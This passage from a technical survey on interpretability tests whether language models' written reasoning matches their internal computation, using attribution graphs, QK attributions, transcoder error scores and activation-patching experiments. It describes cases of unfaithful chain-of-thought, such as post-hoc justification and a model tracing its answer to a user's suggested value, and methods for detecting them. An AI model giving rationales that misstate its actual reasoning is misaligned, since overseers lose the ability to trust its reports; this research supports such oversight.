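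Here $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ at the position that receives information, $b_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ at the position the head might attend to, and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the features' vectors. A large positive term means the two features together increase the head's attention to the second position. Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions.

The researchers also need to know which heads matter for which edge. The number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. To avoid this, they put features into the residual stream at every layer, so that no edge crosses more than one layer of heads. These features come from sparse autoencoders, which are similar to transcoders but reconstruct activations instead of an MLP's output. Each edge's total is then the sum of contributions from the heads in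 one layer. The drawback is that effects through the MLPs are no longer linear, so an edge may describe only the prompt being studied.

#### The aunt and the date

Kamath and colleagues found that the heads that move "Sally" to the end of the text use two overlapping heuristics. They attend to any name, and they also attend specifically to names of aunts and uncles. An earlier set of heads had already copied to the position of "Sally" the information that this name came after "Aunt".

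To test this, Kamath and colleagues reduced the features for "name of an aunt or uncle" on the "Sally" token, but only as inputs to the query-key circuits of the relevant heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. "Sally" was still the only name, so this supports the explanation "Sally is the aunt mentioned earlier" over "Sally is the only name so far". The result doesn't support "Sally is the aunt mentioned most recently", because they left the effect of position for later work.

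For the question about the war, the heads that select B respond to features for a correct answer on the 1945 option. These heads generally attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. When Kamath and colleagues weakened these features on option B and added them to A or C, the model's answer changed. These findings give good support to the explanation "I chose B because 1945 is the correct option."

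The graph contains less evidence for the written step "The war ended in 1945." The features for a correct answer seem to come from features for 1945 as the year the war ended and features for the war's end in the question, but error nodes hide how the information moved between those positions.

Most readers would take "comparing the options" to mean that the model also assessed 1776 and 1865. In a weaker sense, the phrase describes any choice made by attention, because the softmax makes the positions compete. To support the stronger reading, a researcher would have to show that features on those options reduced the attention they received. QK attributions include negative terms at every position, but Kamath and colleagues have to look for the important ones by hand.

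#### Checking an answer without working it out

Tracing attention can also count against a plausible step. When Haiku is asked to answer yes or no to "18+5=23?", it says yes. Kamath and colleagues found that features for numbers 5 apart interact with features for the 5 itself, in "concordance heads" that respond when two things fit together. Other heads, called "discordance heads", respond when things don't fit, as when 6 replaces 5. They saw no clear evidence that the model first computes 23 and then compares it with the number in the question, as the natural explanation "18 plus 5 is 23, which matches" would suggest.

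The same heads seem to check whether a banana is yellow. Kamath and colleagues changed the model's answer from yes to no by replacing a feature for yellow with one for red in the inputs that determine where these heads attend.

In the sum example, "I checked that 23 is 5 more than 18" would match the evidence better than "I added 18 and 5." The evidence against the second sentence is still mostly that the method found no sign of the addition, which the model could do somewhere the method doesn't reach. An ordinary attribution graph could hardly have shown the difference between the two explanations, because it lies in which attention heads carry the information. In the banana example, the features on "banana" that feed the verdict did not clearly differ between the yellow and red versions.

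### Newer ways to trace attention

QK attributions explain a head's attention scores, but the amount of information the head moves depends on its attention weights. As the example with scores of 2, 0 and 0 shows, a position can lose weight without any change in its own score. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents ACC++, a method that explains the weights. For a head that attends to a particular token, ACC++ divides the contributions of earlier parts of the model into small pieces called signals. It ranks the signals by their effect on the weight after the softmax and removes them one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals explain why the head attended to that token. Repeating this for earlier heads produces a whole graph from a single run of the original model, without a transcoder.

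In tests on sentences like the one in which John gives Mary a drink, GPT-2 small's graph depended strongly on the order of the two names, and the same attention heads could receive different signals when the order changed. An explanation such as "the second 'John' refers to the first, so the drink went to Mary" might therefore be true for one order and false for the other, although the same heads are involved. A researcher testing it should trace the actual prompt.

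Many signals are hard to label. Franco and colleagues had one language model describe each signal and another judge whether the description fitted texts where the signal is strong better than random texts. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and only 31% in Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma, a step about where the model looked could easily be among the other 69%. ACC++ also selects signals for their effect on attention, so showing that a signal matters for the answer takes a further experiment. (Franco and colleagues did some of these, and the signals often had a measurable effect.)

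Another approach gives attention its own nodes in the attribution graph. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, April 2026) announced a public tool that does this for Qwen3-1.7B, based on work by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. The tool replaces both the attention layers and the MLPs with sparse features. For each attention feature, it lists the pairs of features that caused it to attend from one position to another. A reader can now check a step like "as stated above" in an attribution graph, at least for this small model. But the replacement is an approximation, so the result still needs testing in the original model.

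*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes attention heads with rules of the form "if $a$ came earlier and $b$ is here, make this output more or less likely". Such rules look promising for judging rationales because they are already close to written steps, as in "if an aunt's name came earlier and the text now says 'Aunt', make that name more likely". *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks, without training autoencoders or probes, for the pairs of features that drive attention.

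Researchers can also change the model to make its attention simpler. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that it leaves most attention connections unused. Across ten attribution graphs, explaining 90% of the edges' strength took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2. But this is a different model, so its graphs can't show whether the ordinary model's explanations were true.

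This makes it possible to test, at least on short prompts, whether the model took something from a particular place, whether it attended there because of a particular property, and whether it compared two things. Kamath and colleagues name an attention head after its role on one prompt and don't expect it to play only that role elsewhere. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, have since introduced an interactive tool for investigating individual heads, which could help check such labels.

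### Features that matter because they are inactive

An attribution graph has nodes only for active features. This is usually convenient because only a tiny fraction of a transcoder's features are active at a given token. But an inactive feature can be essential to an answer if activating it would have changed the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found an example in Haiku's "can't answer" features, which are suppressed when the model recognises a person or a question it can answer.

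Suppose a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, and the model writes, "I know who he is, so I can answer: basketball." If the first part is true, features for Jordan may have kept the "can't answer" features inactive. The graph will show the path from Jordan to basketball, but it will have no nodes for the inactive features, so "I know who he is" will seem to correspond to nothing in the computation. The same gap makes invented answers hard to explain, because the explanation depends on why the "can't answer" features failed to activate.

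A researcher who suspects a particular inactive feature can add it to the graph using the method of Ameisen and colleagues. The feature's input is still the sum of its incoming edges. To use invented numbers, if general features of the question contribute 3 and features for Jordan contribute −5, the total is −2, which is below the threshold, and the negative edge shows what suppressed the feature. It is hard to know which of the millions of inactive features to add.

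Their remedy was to pair prompts about known people with prompts about unknown ones, such as Michael Jordan and the made-up "Michael Batkin", and look at every feature active in at least one of the two. This comparison reveals a "can't answer" feature that is active for Batkin but not for Jordan. One drawback when exploring a model is that the researcher needs some idea of what to contrast. This is less of a problem when judging a rationale, because the written step usually provides that idea. A researcher can test "I know who he is" by replacing the name with an unfamiliar one, and "nothing in this request is harmful" by adding something harmful.

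The comparison only finds candidate features, because Jordan and Batkin differ in many ways besides being known and unknown. A feature that is active for one and not the other may have nothing to do with the answer. The test is to inhibit the features for Jordan on the original prompt. If the "can't answer" features become active and the model declines to answer, the written step "I know who he is, so I can answer" describes a real dependence.

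Ameisen and colleagues also suggest searching for features that are "one ablation away" from being active, which would not require a second prompt. This search could miss a feature that two others suppress if either alone is enough to keep it inactive, because removing one leaves the other in place. Single removals miss redundant routes for the same reason.

### Changing the text also changes attention

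Fixed attention matters for experiments on written reasoning as well as for graphs. If a researcher changes a number in the text, the model may respond by looking somewhere else, and then the experiment no longer measures what the original run depended on. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, provide the best evidence that this happens. (The paper is a master's project at Brown University. The manuscript lists it as submitted to COLM 2026, a conference on language models, but records no acceptance, so it may not have passed peer review.)

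They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as it added three-digit numbers. Because its reasoning varied slightly in form, they prepared 256 chains of thought with identical wording and different numbers. For 111 + 435, the chain splits 435 into 400, 30 and 5 and then goes through three sums:

$$111 + 400 = 511, \qquad 511 + 30 = 541, \qquad 541 + 5 = 546$$

It then states the total twice more before the answer.

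In the first experiment, Kang and colleagues changed one number and looked at the next result. For example, if the second sum begins with 611 instead of 511, a model that uses the written number should continue with 641. Averaged over five steps of the chain, the result changed as predicted in 39.3% of cases. Even when the model only had to copy the previous line's total, it copied the altered number about half the time and otherwise gave the original.

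Kang and colleagues infer that in at least half of those last cases the model had determined its answer independently of the chain of thought. That inference is too strong, because the altered text still contained "541 + 5", from which the model could have calculated the original total.

#### Letting the model continue

They next let the model write on freely after an altered number. Two people labelled 60 continuations:

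- In 44, the model pointed out the error and corrected it.
- In 8, it carried on with the error and then gave the correct answer anyway.
- In 6, it added an unnecessary step that brought it back to the correct answer, such as writing 175 as 500 − 325.
- In 2, it followed the error to a wrong answer.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled all 3,072 continuations and put 66.6% in the first group and 11.7% in the last. The researchers had adjusted its instructions until it agreed with the human labels on 57 of the 60, so its accuracy on the rest may be lower.

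The third group looks like justification after the fact, because the model seems to introduce 500 − 325 just to reach a total it already has. The first group is harder to interpret, because a model that writes "Wait" may have detected either that the sum is wrong or that the text was heading away from an answer it had already computed. In either case, these texts show how the model handles an error, not how it would have reached 541 if nobody had changed anything.

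#### Changing activations instead of text

The remaining experiments focus on the step 511 + 30 = 541. When Kang and colleagues changed the 511 in this step, the model wrote the altered result in only 21.1% of cases.

To find out why, they left the text unchanged and replaced the activations at that number, one layer at a time, with activations from a run with a different number. Between layers 5 and 19, this usually produced the altered result. In earlier or later layers, the model mostly wrote the original result. Kang and colleagues suggest that the early layers compare the number with the rest of the text and mark it if something is wrong. An activation copied into a middle layer has no such mark because it comes from a run in which the number was correct. By the last layers, it is presumably too late to change the result.

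Replacing the activations in all layers up to a given one gave a similar pattern. This suggests that the pattern depends on the state of the altered position itself, not on whether the rest of the model had a clean start.

Kang and colleagues found a candidate for the mark, a direction in the activations that earlier research had identified as making models go back and reconsider. Subtracting it at layer 12 raised the rate from 21.1% to 56.6%, while subtracting random directions of similar size had no real effect. But the average difference between altered and unaltered activations barely points in this direction, so they call the result inconclusive.

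#### Fixing the attention pattern

The last experiment tests whether the model avoids an altered number by changing its attention. Kang and colleagues recorded attention patterns from 20 other additions, once with the text intact and once with a number altered. They then altered the 511 as before and forced the model to use one of the recorded patterns. The table gives the results and some from the paper's appendix, in which the model's attention was not forced. The "first 511" is the result of the first sum, and the "second 511" is the number that begins the next sum.

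| What changed | Attention | Result changed as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| First 511 | free | 9.4% |
| Second 511 | free | 21.1% |
| Second 511 | fixed, from altered runs | 14.7% |
| Second 511 | fixed, from clean runs | 73.3% |
| Both 511s | free | 100% |

With attention fixed from clean runs, the model used the altered number more than three times as often as with attention free. The patterns from altered runs serve as a control. They also force the model to look where another run looked, yet they lowered the rate slightly, so fixing the pattern doesn't by itself make the model follow the text. (The 73.3% has nothing to do with the 44 corrections out of 60, which happen to be the same percentage.)

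### What fixed attention reveals

Kang and colleagues take the 73.3% as a sign that the model normally attends to the written 511 and uses it. In their view, attention shifts elsewhere when someone alters the number, so an experiment that leaves attention free to change underestimates how much the original run depended on the text.

One could reply that when the model adds normally, it may check a number and attend elsewhere if the number seems wrong. Fixing attention prevents this, so the model has to use information from a number it would otherwise have avoided. The result then describes a combination of one run's attention and another run's content that would never occur naturally.

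The combination can also fail. For the first sum, imposing attention patterns from altered runs tended to make the model write random numbers that resembled either the original result or the altered one. For the step that copies the total, fixing either kind of pattern lowered the rate below its level with free attention. Kang and colleagues suspect that a mismatch between where the heads attend and the information at those positions damages the computation.

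For this step, however, the last row of the table favours the first reading, because that test held nothing fixed, including attention. When both copies of 511 changed together, the model followed them every time, even though the question still contained the original numbers and the text now included the false sum 111 + 400 = 611. The low rate of 21.1% therefore seems to reflect a conflict between the two copies. Another result in the appendix fits this explanation. When the researchers changed only the second 511 and the sum before it, so that the two agreed, the rate rose to 52.7%.

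Neither reading is simply wrong, because they answer different questions. Attention should be left free when testing whether the model could still have reached 541 with a faulty 511, since rerouting is part of the answer. But whether "511 + 30 = 541" describes the pass that wrote 541 is a question about a run with no faulty 511 to avoid. Fixing attention then serves the same purpose as holding a suspected backup at its original value. Using the attention pattern from that run, as attribution graphs do, would be better still, but Kang and colleagues avoided this to separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of imposing it.

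Holding attention fixed can also affect the results of tests of attribution graphs. When Kamath and colleagues changed the attention patterns of some heads, they needed fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect if they held the other heads' attention fixed, probably because those heads otherwise compensated for the change. Researchers should therefore run each intervention both with attention fixed and with it free to change. A written step that passes only with attention fixed may still be a true account of the original run, but more of the evidence for it comes from an artificial combination of changed activations and unchanged attention. A check like changing both copies is then more valuable.

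Even the 100% result shows only that the 541 depends on the written 511, not that the model added 30 to it. Kang and colleagues changed only the hundreds digit, from 511 to 611 for example, so a model that copied the 6 and got the 41 from somewhere else would have passed every time. Showing that the model added 30 would require changing the 30 as well.

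## How much unexplained error a verdict can bear

Suppose Haiku writes "Dallas is in Texas, whose capital is Austin", and the graph for "Austin" has a path through Texas. Suppose also that more than a third of the influence on "Austin" starts in error nodes. Whether the sentence still counts as a match depends on what the unexplained part could contain. A graph can fall short of the model in three ways:

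- Reconstruction error: the transcoder's features don't add up to the true output of the MLPs, and the difference goes into error nodes.
- Pruning: the transcoder found a feature, but the researcher removed it to make the graph readable.
- Difference of mechanism: the replacement model produces the right activations in a different way from the original.

Frozen attention leaves a further gap, which a better transcoder wouldn't close. A researcher can measure the first two on the graph itself, but the third requires a comparison with the original model.

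### Two scores for one graph

Ameisen and colleagues measure the unexplained part with the influence matrix $B = (I - N)^{-1} - I$, which they also use for pruning. $N$ holds the normalised edge weights. The entry $B_{v,u}$ is the sum of the strengths of all paths from node $u$ to node $v$, where a path's strength is the product of its normalised edge weights.

A graph with five nodes and invented weights shows how this works. D is the token "Dallas", E is an error node, T is a Texas feature, S is a feature for saying "Austin", and L is the logit for "Austin".

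| Target | Incoming edges | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| T | 6 from D, −2 from E | 0.75, 0.25 |
| S | 3 from T, 2 from E | 0.6, 0.4 |
| L | 4 from S, 1 from T | 0.8, 0.2 |

T reaches the logit directly with strength 0.2 and through S with strength 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so its total influence is 0.68. D acts only through T, which gives it 0.68 × 0.75 = 0.51. The error node acts through both features and gets 0.68 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.49. The same procedure for the other targets gives the rest of $B$:

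| Influence on | D | E | T | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0 |
| L | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.8 |

Every path starts at a token or an error node, because only these have no inputs, so the first two entries in each row add up to 1. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the logit that starts at tokens, which is 0.51 here.

The completeness score is more lenient. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, define it as

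$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{L,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{L,v}}$$

where $f_v$ is the share of node $v$'s input that doesn't come from error nodes. The sum runs over the features and the logit, which counts with weight 1. In the example, $f_T$ is 0.75, $f_S$ is 0.6 and $f_L$ is 1, so the score is (0.51 + 0.48 + 1) / (0.68 + 0.8 + 1) = 0.80.

The same graph is thus 51% explained by one score and 80% by the other. The denominator, 2.48, turns out to be the average number of edges on a path to the logit, weighted by the strength of the path. The numerator falls short of it by exactly the influence that starts at error nodes, 0.49. It follows that

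$$1 - \text{completeness} = \frac{1 - \text{replacement}}{\text{average path length}}$$

If error nodes have the same influence in two graphs, the graph with longer paths gets the better completeness score. The replacement score is usually more useful than the completeness score for judging a rationale, because a rationale tends to describe a whole route from the question to the answer.

### Scores in practice

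The largest transcoder for the 18-layer research model left 11.5% of the MLP output unexplained, and the largest one for Haiku left 21.7%. Researchers have since trained cross-layer transcoders for open models. Zhuo and colleagues trained them for the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a software library for training them and reports results for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B.

| Model | Reconstruction error | Replacement | Completeness |
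|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 11.5% | 0.61 (one graph) | 0.80 (one graph) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% | – | – |
| GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | about 20–30% | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The rows come from different prompts and transcoders, so we can't use them to rank the models. But they show that a single figure can mislead. In the Qwen graphs, 38% of the influence on the answer starts in error nodes, but someone who read only that the graphs are 90% complete might assume that a tenth of the computation is missing.

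The 18-layer model's scores are for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which it completes with "telephone". With per-layer transcoders, completeness is almost the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score falls to 0.37. Each node's inputs are about as well explained as before, but a longer chain has more places where an error can enter.

Reconstruction error doesn't determine the scores either. Zhuo and colleagues compared four ways of limiting the number of active features. The method with the worst reconstruction, at 32.2%, had the second-best replacement score, 0.589, apparently because it used more features per token and so provided more labelled paths. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) point out in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that, at the extreme, a graph made of every neuron in the model has a replacement score of 1. Such a graph would be impossible to read,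 even though it technically leaves nothing unexplained.

They also found that unexplained variance is a poor predictor of how much the output suffers. In Gemma 3 4B they kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a linear correction for what this removed. This method left much more variance unexplained than transcoders do, but it reproduced the model's output probabilities better. So some of the variance a transcoder explains has little effect on what the model writes, and presumably the same is true of some of the variance it misses.

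#### The cost of pruning

When Ameisen and colleagues score a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as errors. These are the results for one acronym prompt:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

At the default, 30% of the weighted input is unaccounted for, and restoring 181 nodes recovers more than half of that. This gap is much less serious than reconstruction error, because the removed features still have labels and a researcher can inspect them. Adding nodes also has diminishing returns, since going from 27 to 55 raises the score by 0.12, while going from 137 to 236 raises it by only 0.04.

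Grouping features can lower the scores again. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, both scores count only the features that belong to a supernode, so leaving a feature ungrouped has the same effect as omitting it. Ameisen and colleagues don't score their simplified diagrams at all. A score of 0.80 for a full graph is therefore little evidence about the six-box diagram that a reader compares with the rationale.

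### Exact agreement, different mechanism

Error terms make the local replacement model's output match the original's exactly, but they stay constant when the input changes. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 3, and the transcoder has learned to multiply by 2. For an input of 4, the layer gives 12 and the transcoder gives 8, so the error term is 4. If an intervention raises the input to 5, the layer gives 15, but the replacement gives 10 + 4 = 14. The error term is correct only for the original input because it contains no information about how the layer works.

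A transcoder with no reconstruction error could still be wrong about the mechanism. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders on a network that outputs the absolute value of each number in its input, handling each number separately. The training data was random except for one repeated input, which had 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. When that input made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a single feature for it. The network has no such feature, and the transcoder learned it because the sparsity penalty favours one active feature over three.

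A simplified version of that feature adds up the first three numbers, subtracts 2, and writes the result in all three places. For (1, 1, 1) it gives (1, 1, 1), which matches the network's output. For (0.9, 1, 1) the network gives (0.9, 1, 1), but the feature gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). Suppose the network could explain its answer to the first input and wrote, "I took the absolute value of each number." That would be true, but the graph would show the network recognising a familiar input. Readers would get no warning from an error node, because the feature reproduces the network's output exactly on this input.

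*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a milder version of this in a testbed where the true features are known. Its transcoder had a normalised error of only 0.01, but the vectors it learned for each feature's output had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, or an angle of about 45°.

#### Comparing the two models

Comparing Jacobians can reveal such differences. A layer's Jacobian is a matrix showing how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. In Olah's example, the network's Jacobian at the recurring input has nonzero entries only on the diagonal, since each output depends on one input, while the transcoder's mixes the first three inputs. When he penalised such mismatches during training, the memorised feature disappeared. He describes the note as very preliminary. He doesn't expect a good transcoder to match a real model's Jacobian perfectly, because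 neurons that represent several concepts at once add many small effects, which an explanation can reasonably ignore.

Even with that allowance, the agreement in real models looks low. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of Gemma 3 4B's MLPs with those of openly available transcoders. In one late layer the alignment was about 0.3, where 1 would mean the two point in the same direction. Features that closely follow a single neuron accounted for essentially all of this alignment, and the other features alone had an alignment of about 0.05.

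They also trained transcoders for that layer twice from different random starting points. With 256,000 features, those with a close counterpart in the other run accounted for only about a fifth of all activations. If a written step matches a feature that disappears when someone retrains the transcoder, the match is weak evidence about the model. This may be less of a problem for rationales, because a group of Texas features could reappear as a group even if no single member did. They tested per-layer transcoders, and their few results for cross-layer ones are preliminary.

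Interventions provide a more direct comparison. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn from the original model and measured how much later features changed. The Spearman rank correlation between these changes and the influence the graph predicts was 0.72. That is good enough for choosing which paths to test, but it doesn't show that any particular path is real. Part of the correlation also comes from direct effects, for which predictions and measurements agree almost automatically.

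In the test of mechanistic faithfulness on the 18-layer model, the cosine similarity one layer after a perturbation was about 0.8, and the normalised squared difference was about 0.4. Two arrows of equal length that point 37° apart differ by the same amount. The discrepancies grow in later layers, more in the sizes of the changes than in their directions. The graph therefore supports a claim about neighbouring steps better than a claim that links an early step to a much later one.

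Their larger transcoders reconstructed the model better but matched its responses to perturbation slightly less well. Lowering reconstruction error can therefore worsen the match under perturbation, so a low reconstruction error can't replace an intervention.

Lindsey and colleagues give two possible reasons why an intervention might contradict the graph. Mechanisms missing from the graph may have overwhelmed a real effect, or the graph may show a multi-step effect that doesn't exist in the original model. Tracing the effect one step at a time can help distinguish between the two.

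### A share of influence is not an effect

The influence matrix uses absolute values, so a feature that lowers a logit counts the same as one that raises it. In the five-node graph, the error node lowers the input of T by 2 and raises the input of S by 2. If we assume for simplicity that a feature's activation equals its input, T has an activation of 4, S has an activation of 5, and the logit is 5.

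Without the error node, T would rise to 6. Its edges to S and L would grow in proportion, to 4.5 and 1.5. S would fall from 5 to 4.5, and its edge to L would shrink from 4 to 3.6. The logit would then be 3.6 + 1.5 = 5.1, so removing a node with 49% of the influence would change the logit by 2%.

Conversely, a feature that receives 50, −50 and 2 is active only because of the 2, which makes up about 2% of its input in absolute terms. If that edge came from an error node, it would barely lower the completeness score, even though the feature would be inactive without it.

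Influence is still useful for deciding what to examine. Ameisen and colleagues found that it predicts the effect of removing a feature better than the feature's activation or its direct edge to the logit does. But a route with 25% of the influence is not a quarter of the reason for the answer, and removing it won't necessarily lower the answer's probability by a quarter.

### A route with a quarter of the influence

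Suppose the graph for "Austin" divides as follows. The shares are invented, but the total from error nodes matches the real score of 0.61 for the "telephone" prompt.

| Source of influence | Share |
|---|---|
| Stated route, from Dallas through Texas | 25% |
| Rival route, from Dallas directly to Austin | 20% |
| Other routes from the prompt | 16% |
| Error nodes | 39% |

If the shares are accurate, the claim "The model used a route through Texas" still holds. Nothing in the error nodes could remove a labelled path, so the remaining doubt is whether the original model has the path too, and an intervention can test that.

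With 39 points unexplained, we can't conclude that the route through Texas was the main one. If just over 5 of those points belong to the rival and none to the stated route, the rival is ahead. A third route that the transcoder missed entirely could account for up to 39 points, more than either of the other two. The claim would be safe only if the stated route's share exceeded the rival's share plus all of the error. For example, if the stated route had 55%, the largest rival 5% and the error nodes 30%, no division of the error could put another route ahead.

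The claim "The model used no other route" is false, because the graph also contains the direct route. If the direct route were absent and the stated route had all 45%, the claim would still be undetermined, because the unexplained 39% could hide another route, as could even a few per cent.

These limits are less strict than they look, because an edge from an error node is a sum of contributions that can partly cancel. An edge of 1 could be the sum of 5 and −4. A better transcoder would then show nine units of influence, counted in absolute value, where the old graph had one, and the shares of all the other edges into that node would shrink. The calculation can therefore show that a claim about ranking is unsafe, but it can't prove that one is safe.

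### Where the error enters

In the small graph, 17 of the error node's 49 points pass through the Texas feature, T. The error affects the two halves of "Dallas is in Texas, whose capital is Austin" differently. The first half is about what activated T, and 75% of the influence on T starts at "Dallas". The second half is about what activated S. T supplies 60% of the direct input to S, but counting all paths, more than half of the influence on S starts at the error node. These figures are in the rows of $B$ for T and S, and they are more relevant to the two claims than either overall score, which averages over nodes that the sentence doesn't mention.

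Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which the error falls where an explanation is most needed. A user asks for an Office macro that would find and extract passwords, disguising the request with scrambled letters and capitals, and the model refuses. The graph has refusal-related features at the start of the model's turn, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words are error nodes, so the graph can't show where the refusal came from.

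Imagine two explanations that the model might give:

- "You asked for malware, so I declined."
- "The strange spelling looked like an attempt to get round my rules, so I declined."

The refusal features fit both explanations equally well. The explanations differ in what activated those features, and the graph is missing that part. The same amount of error might not have mattered if it had come from the punctuation, or from late layers that only adjust the wording.

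Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the transcoder did badly because the prompt is so unlike its training data. If so, transcoders will do worst on unusual requests, where people may most want to check an explanation.

Error also varies by layer. When Zhuo and colleagues gave each layer of Qwen the same number of active features, the unexplained variance was about 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last. Their own method lets harder layers use more features, but it lowers the error in those middle layers by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. This makes rationales harder to judge, because the abstract features that an intermediate step might correspond to are common in the middle of a model. Input tokens and output words are the easiest to label, so a graph can cover both ends well and still miss the step in question.

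### Finding a step and failing to find one

Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme before it writes the line that leads up to it. Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned word in about half of the poems they examined. For the rest, they can't tell whether the model didn't plan or the transcoder had no feature for the word. If Haiku had written "I picked the rhyme first" about each poem, the graphs would support that claim where the features were found, but couldn't confirm or refute it for the other poems.

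Unexplained error mostly weakens conclusions drawn from a step's absence from the graph, as an example with invented rates shows. Suppose that half of the steps in a set of rationales are real, and that the graph shows 60% of the real steps but also appears to show 5% of the steps that aren't real. A step that appears in the graph then has a 92% probability of being real, and one that doesn't appear still has a 30% probability. If a better transcoder showed 90% of the real steps, the first probability would rise only to 95%, while the second would fall to 10%.

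Unexplained error can weaken faithful verdicts too. Confirming "I said Austin only because Dallas is in Texas" requires evidence that nothing else led to the answer, and the error could hide another cause. Some unfaithful verdicts can tolerate error because they rest on something the researchers found. In the cosine problem, they traced Haiku's 0.8 back to the user's suggested answer. Haiku might still have calculated the cosine in a way they couldn't see, but that calculation evidently didn't determine the result.

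For a conclusion that does rest on absence, the researcher needs some idea of how often the graph would have shown the step. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* attempts something like this. It reports that a model with 0.6 billion parameters lacks a circuit for extracting information, and defends the finding by pointing out that the replacement model chose the same next token as the original in 98.7% of cases. (The 50% for the 18-layer model isn't comparable, since those prompts excluded the easy ones.)

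The defence partly succeeds. A replacement model without error terms relies only on its features, so if it gets the right answers, those features are sufficient to produce them. But it could produce them differently from the original model, as the cross-layer transcoder does in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, where a lookup table replaces a two-step calculation. Matching answers therefore make reconstruction error an unlikely explanation for the missing circuit, but the two models may still use different mechanisms.

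Steps of the same kind that the model is known to compute would provide better evidence. Patel and colleagues found a group for the intermediate place in 97 of 100 prompts like the one about Dallas. If a graph from the same model and transcoder showed no state for the intermediate place in another such prompt, that would be fairly strong evidence that the model had skipped that step. The rate wouldn't apply to arithmetic, where their groups almost never described a mechanism.

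### What would justify a threshold

Nobody seems to have proposed a minimum score that a graph must reach before it can be used to judge a rationale. Ameisen and colleagues use the scores to compare transcoders and to flag prompts that their method handles poorly, but don't regard the scores as fundamental quantities to optimise. Zhuo and colleagues and *CLT-Forge* also report scores without setting a minimum.

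A single threshold for unexplained error would probably be a mistake, because the tolerable amount depends on the claim. In the invented case about Austin, 39% unexplained error was acceptable for claiming that a route existed but far too much for claiming that it was the main one. Each type of claim would need its own threshold, applied to the part of the graph that the claim is about.

Researchers could set a limit by testing annotators on written steps whose truth can be established without the graph. Some steps could come from small networks with known mechanisms, and others from language models in which interchange interventions have already shown whether the step matches the computation. Annotators would judge the steps from graphs alone, and the researchers would then check how the rate of wrong verdicts changes with the amount of error around the relevant nodes. If annotators often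 claimed wrongly that a computation was present only when 60% of the influence on those nodes started at errors, but often claimed wrongly that one was absent at 10%, researchers could reasonably use those figures to set a separate limit for each kind of claim.

Known answers are easiest to get from small networks, but these are also the least like a language model, so limits derived from them might be too generous. The acceptable rate of mistakes also depends on the purpose. Someone choosing which rationales to investigate further can tolerate more wrong verdicts than someone who wants to rely on a rationale.

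Any limit on unexplained error also determines which prompts get a verdict. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they present are a biased sample. If researchers judge only the rationales with readable graphs, the share they find faithful may differ from the share among the rest. Prompts that a transcoder handles well are likely to resemble its training data, and a model may explain its reasoning more or less accurately on familiar problems than on unfamiliar ones.

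## Automated match scores and the labels they are tested on

Annotating attribution graphs by hand is slow, and a chain of thought may need a graph for every sentence. Four recent methods use a model's activations to judge written reasoning automatically. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) introduce Circuit-based Reasoning Verification, or CRV, in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. CRV predicts whether a step is wrong from the graph of that step. CIE-Scorer, from *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, measures the distance between a chain of thought and graphs of the computation behind it. For explanations that follow the answer, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, check whether the concepts in the text play a part in the model's computation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From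 Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, remove features that a model uses both with and without written reasoning, and measure how much less likely its answer becomes.

| Method | Written side | Internal side | What counts as agreement | Scored against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRV | one step | statistics of the step's graph | nothing; it predicts errors | whether the step is correct |
| CIE-Scorer | average activations over each sentence | a vector made from each sentence's graph | a small distance between two graphs | human labels |
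| NeuroFaith | concepts in an explanation | activations before the answer | the concept is readable, or erasing it changes the answer's probability | older measures, in a test with edited prompts |
| Causal-grounding test | a whole chain of thought | features active at the answer | removing shared features lowers the answer's probability | removal of other features |

### Correct steps and faithful steps

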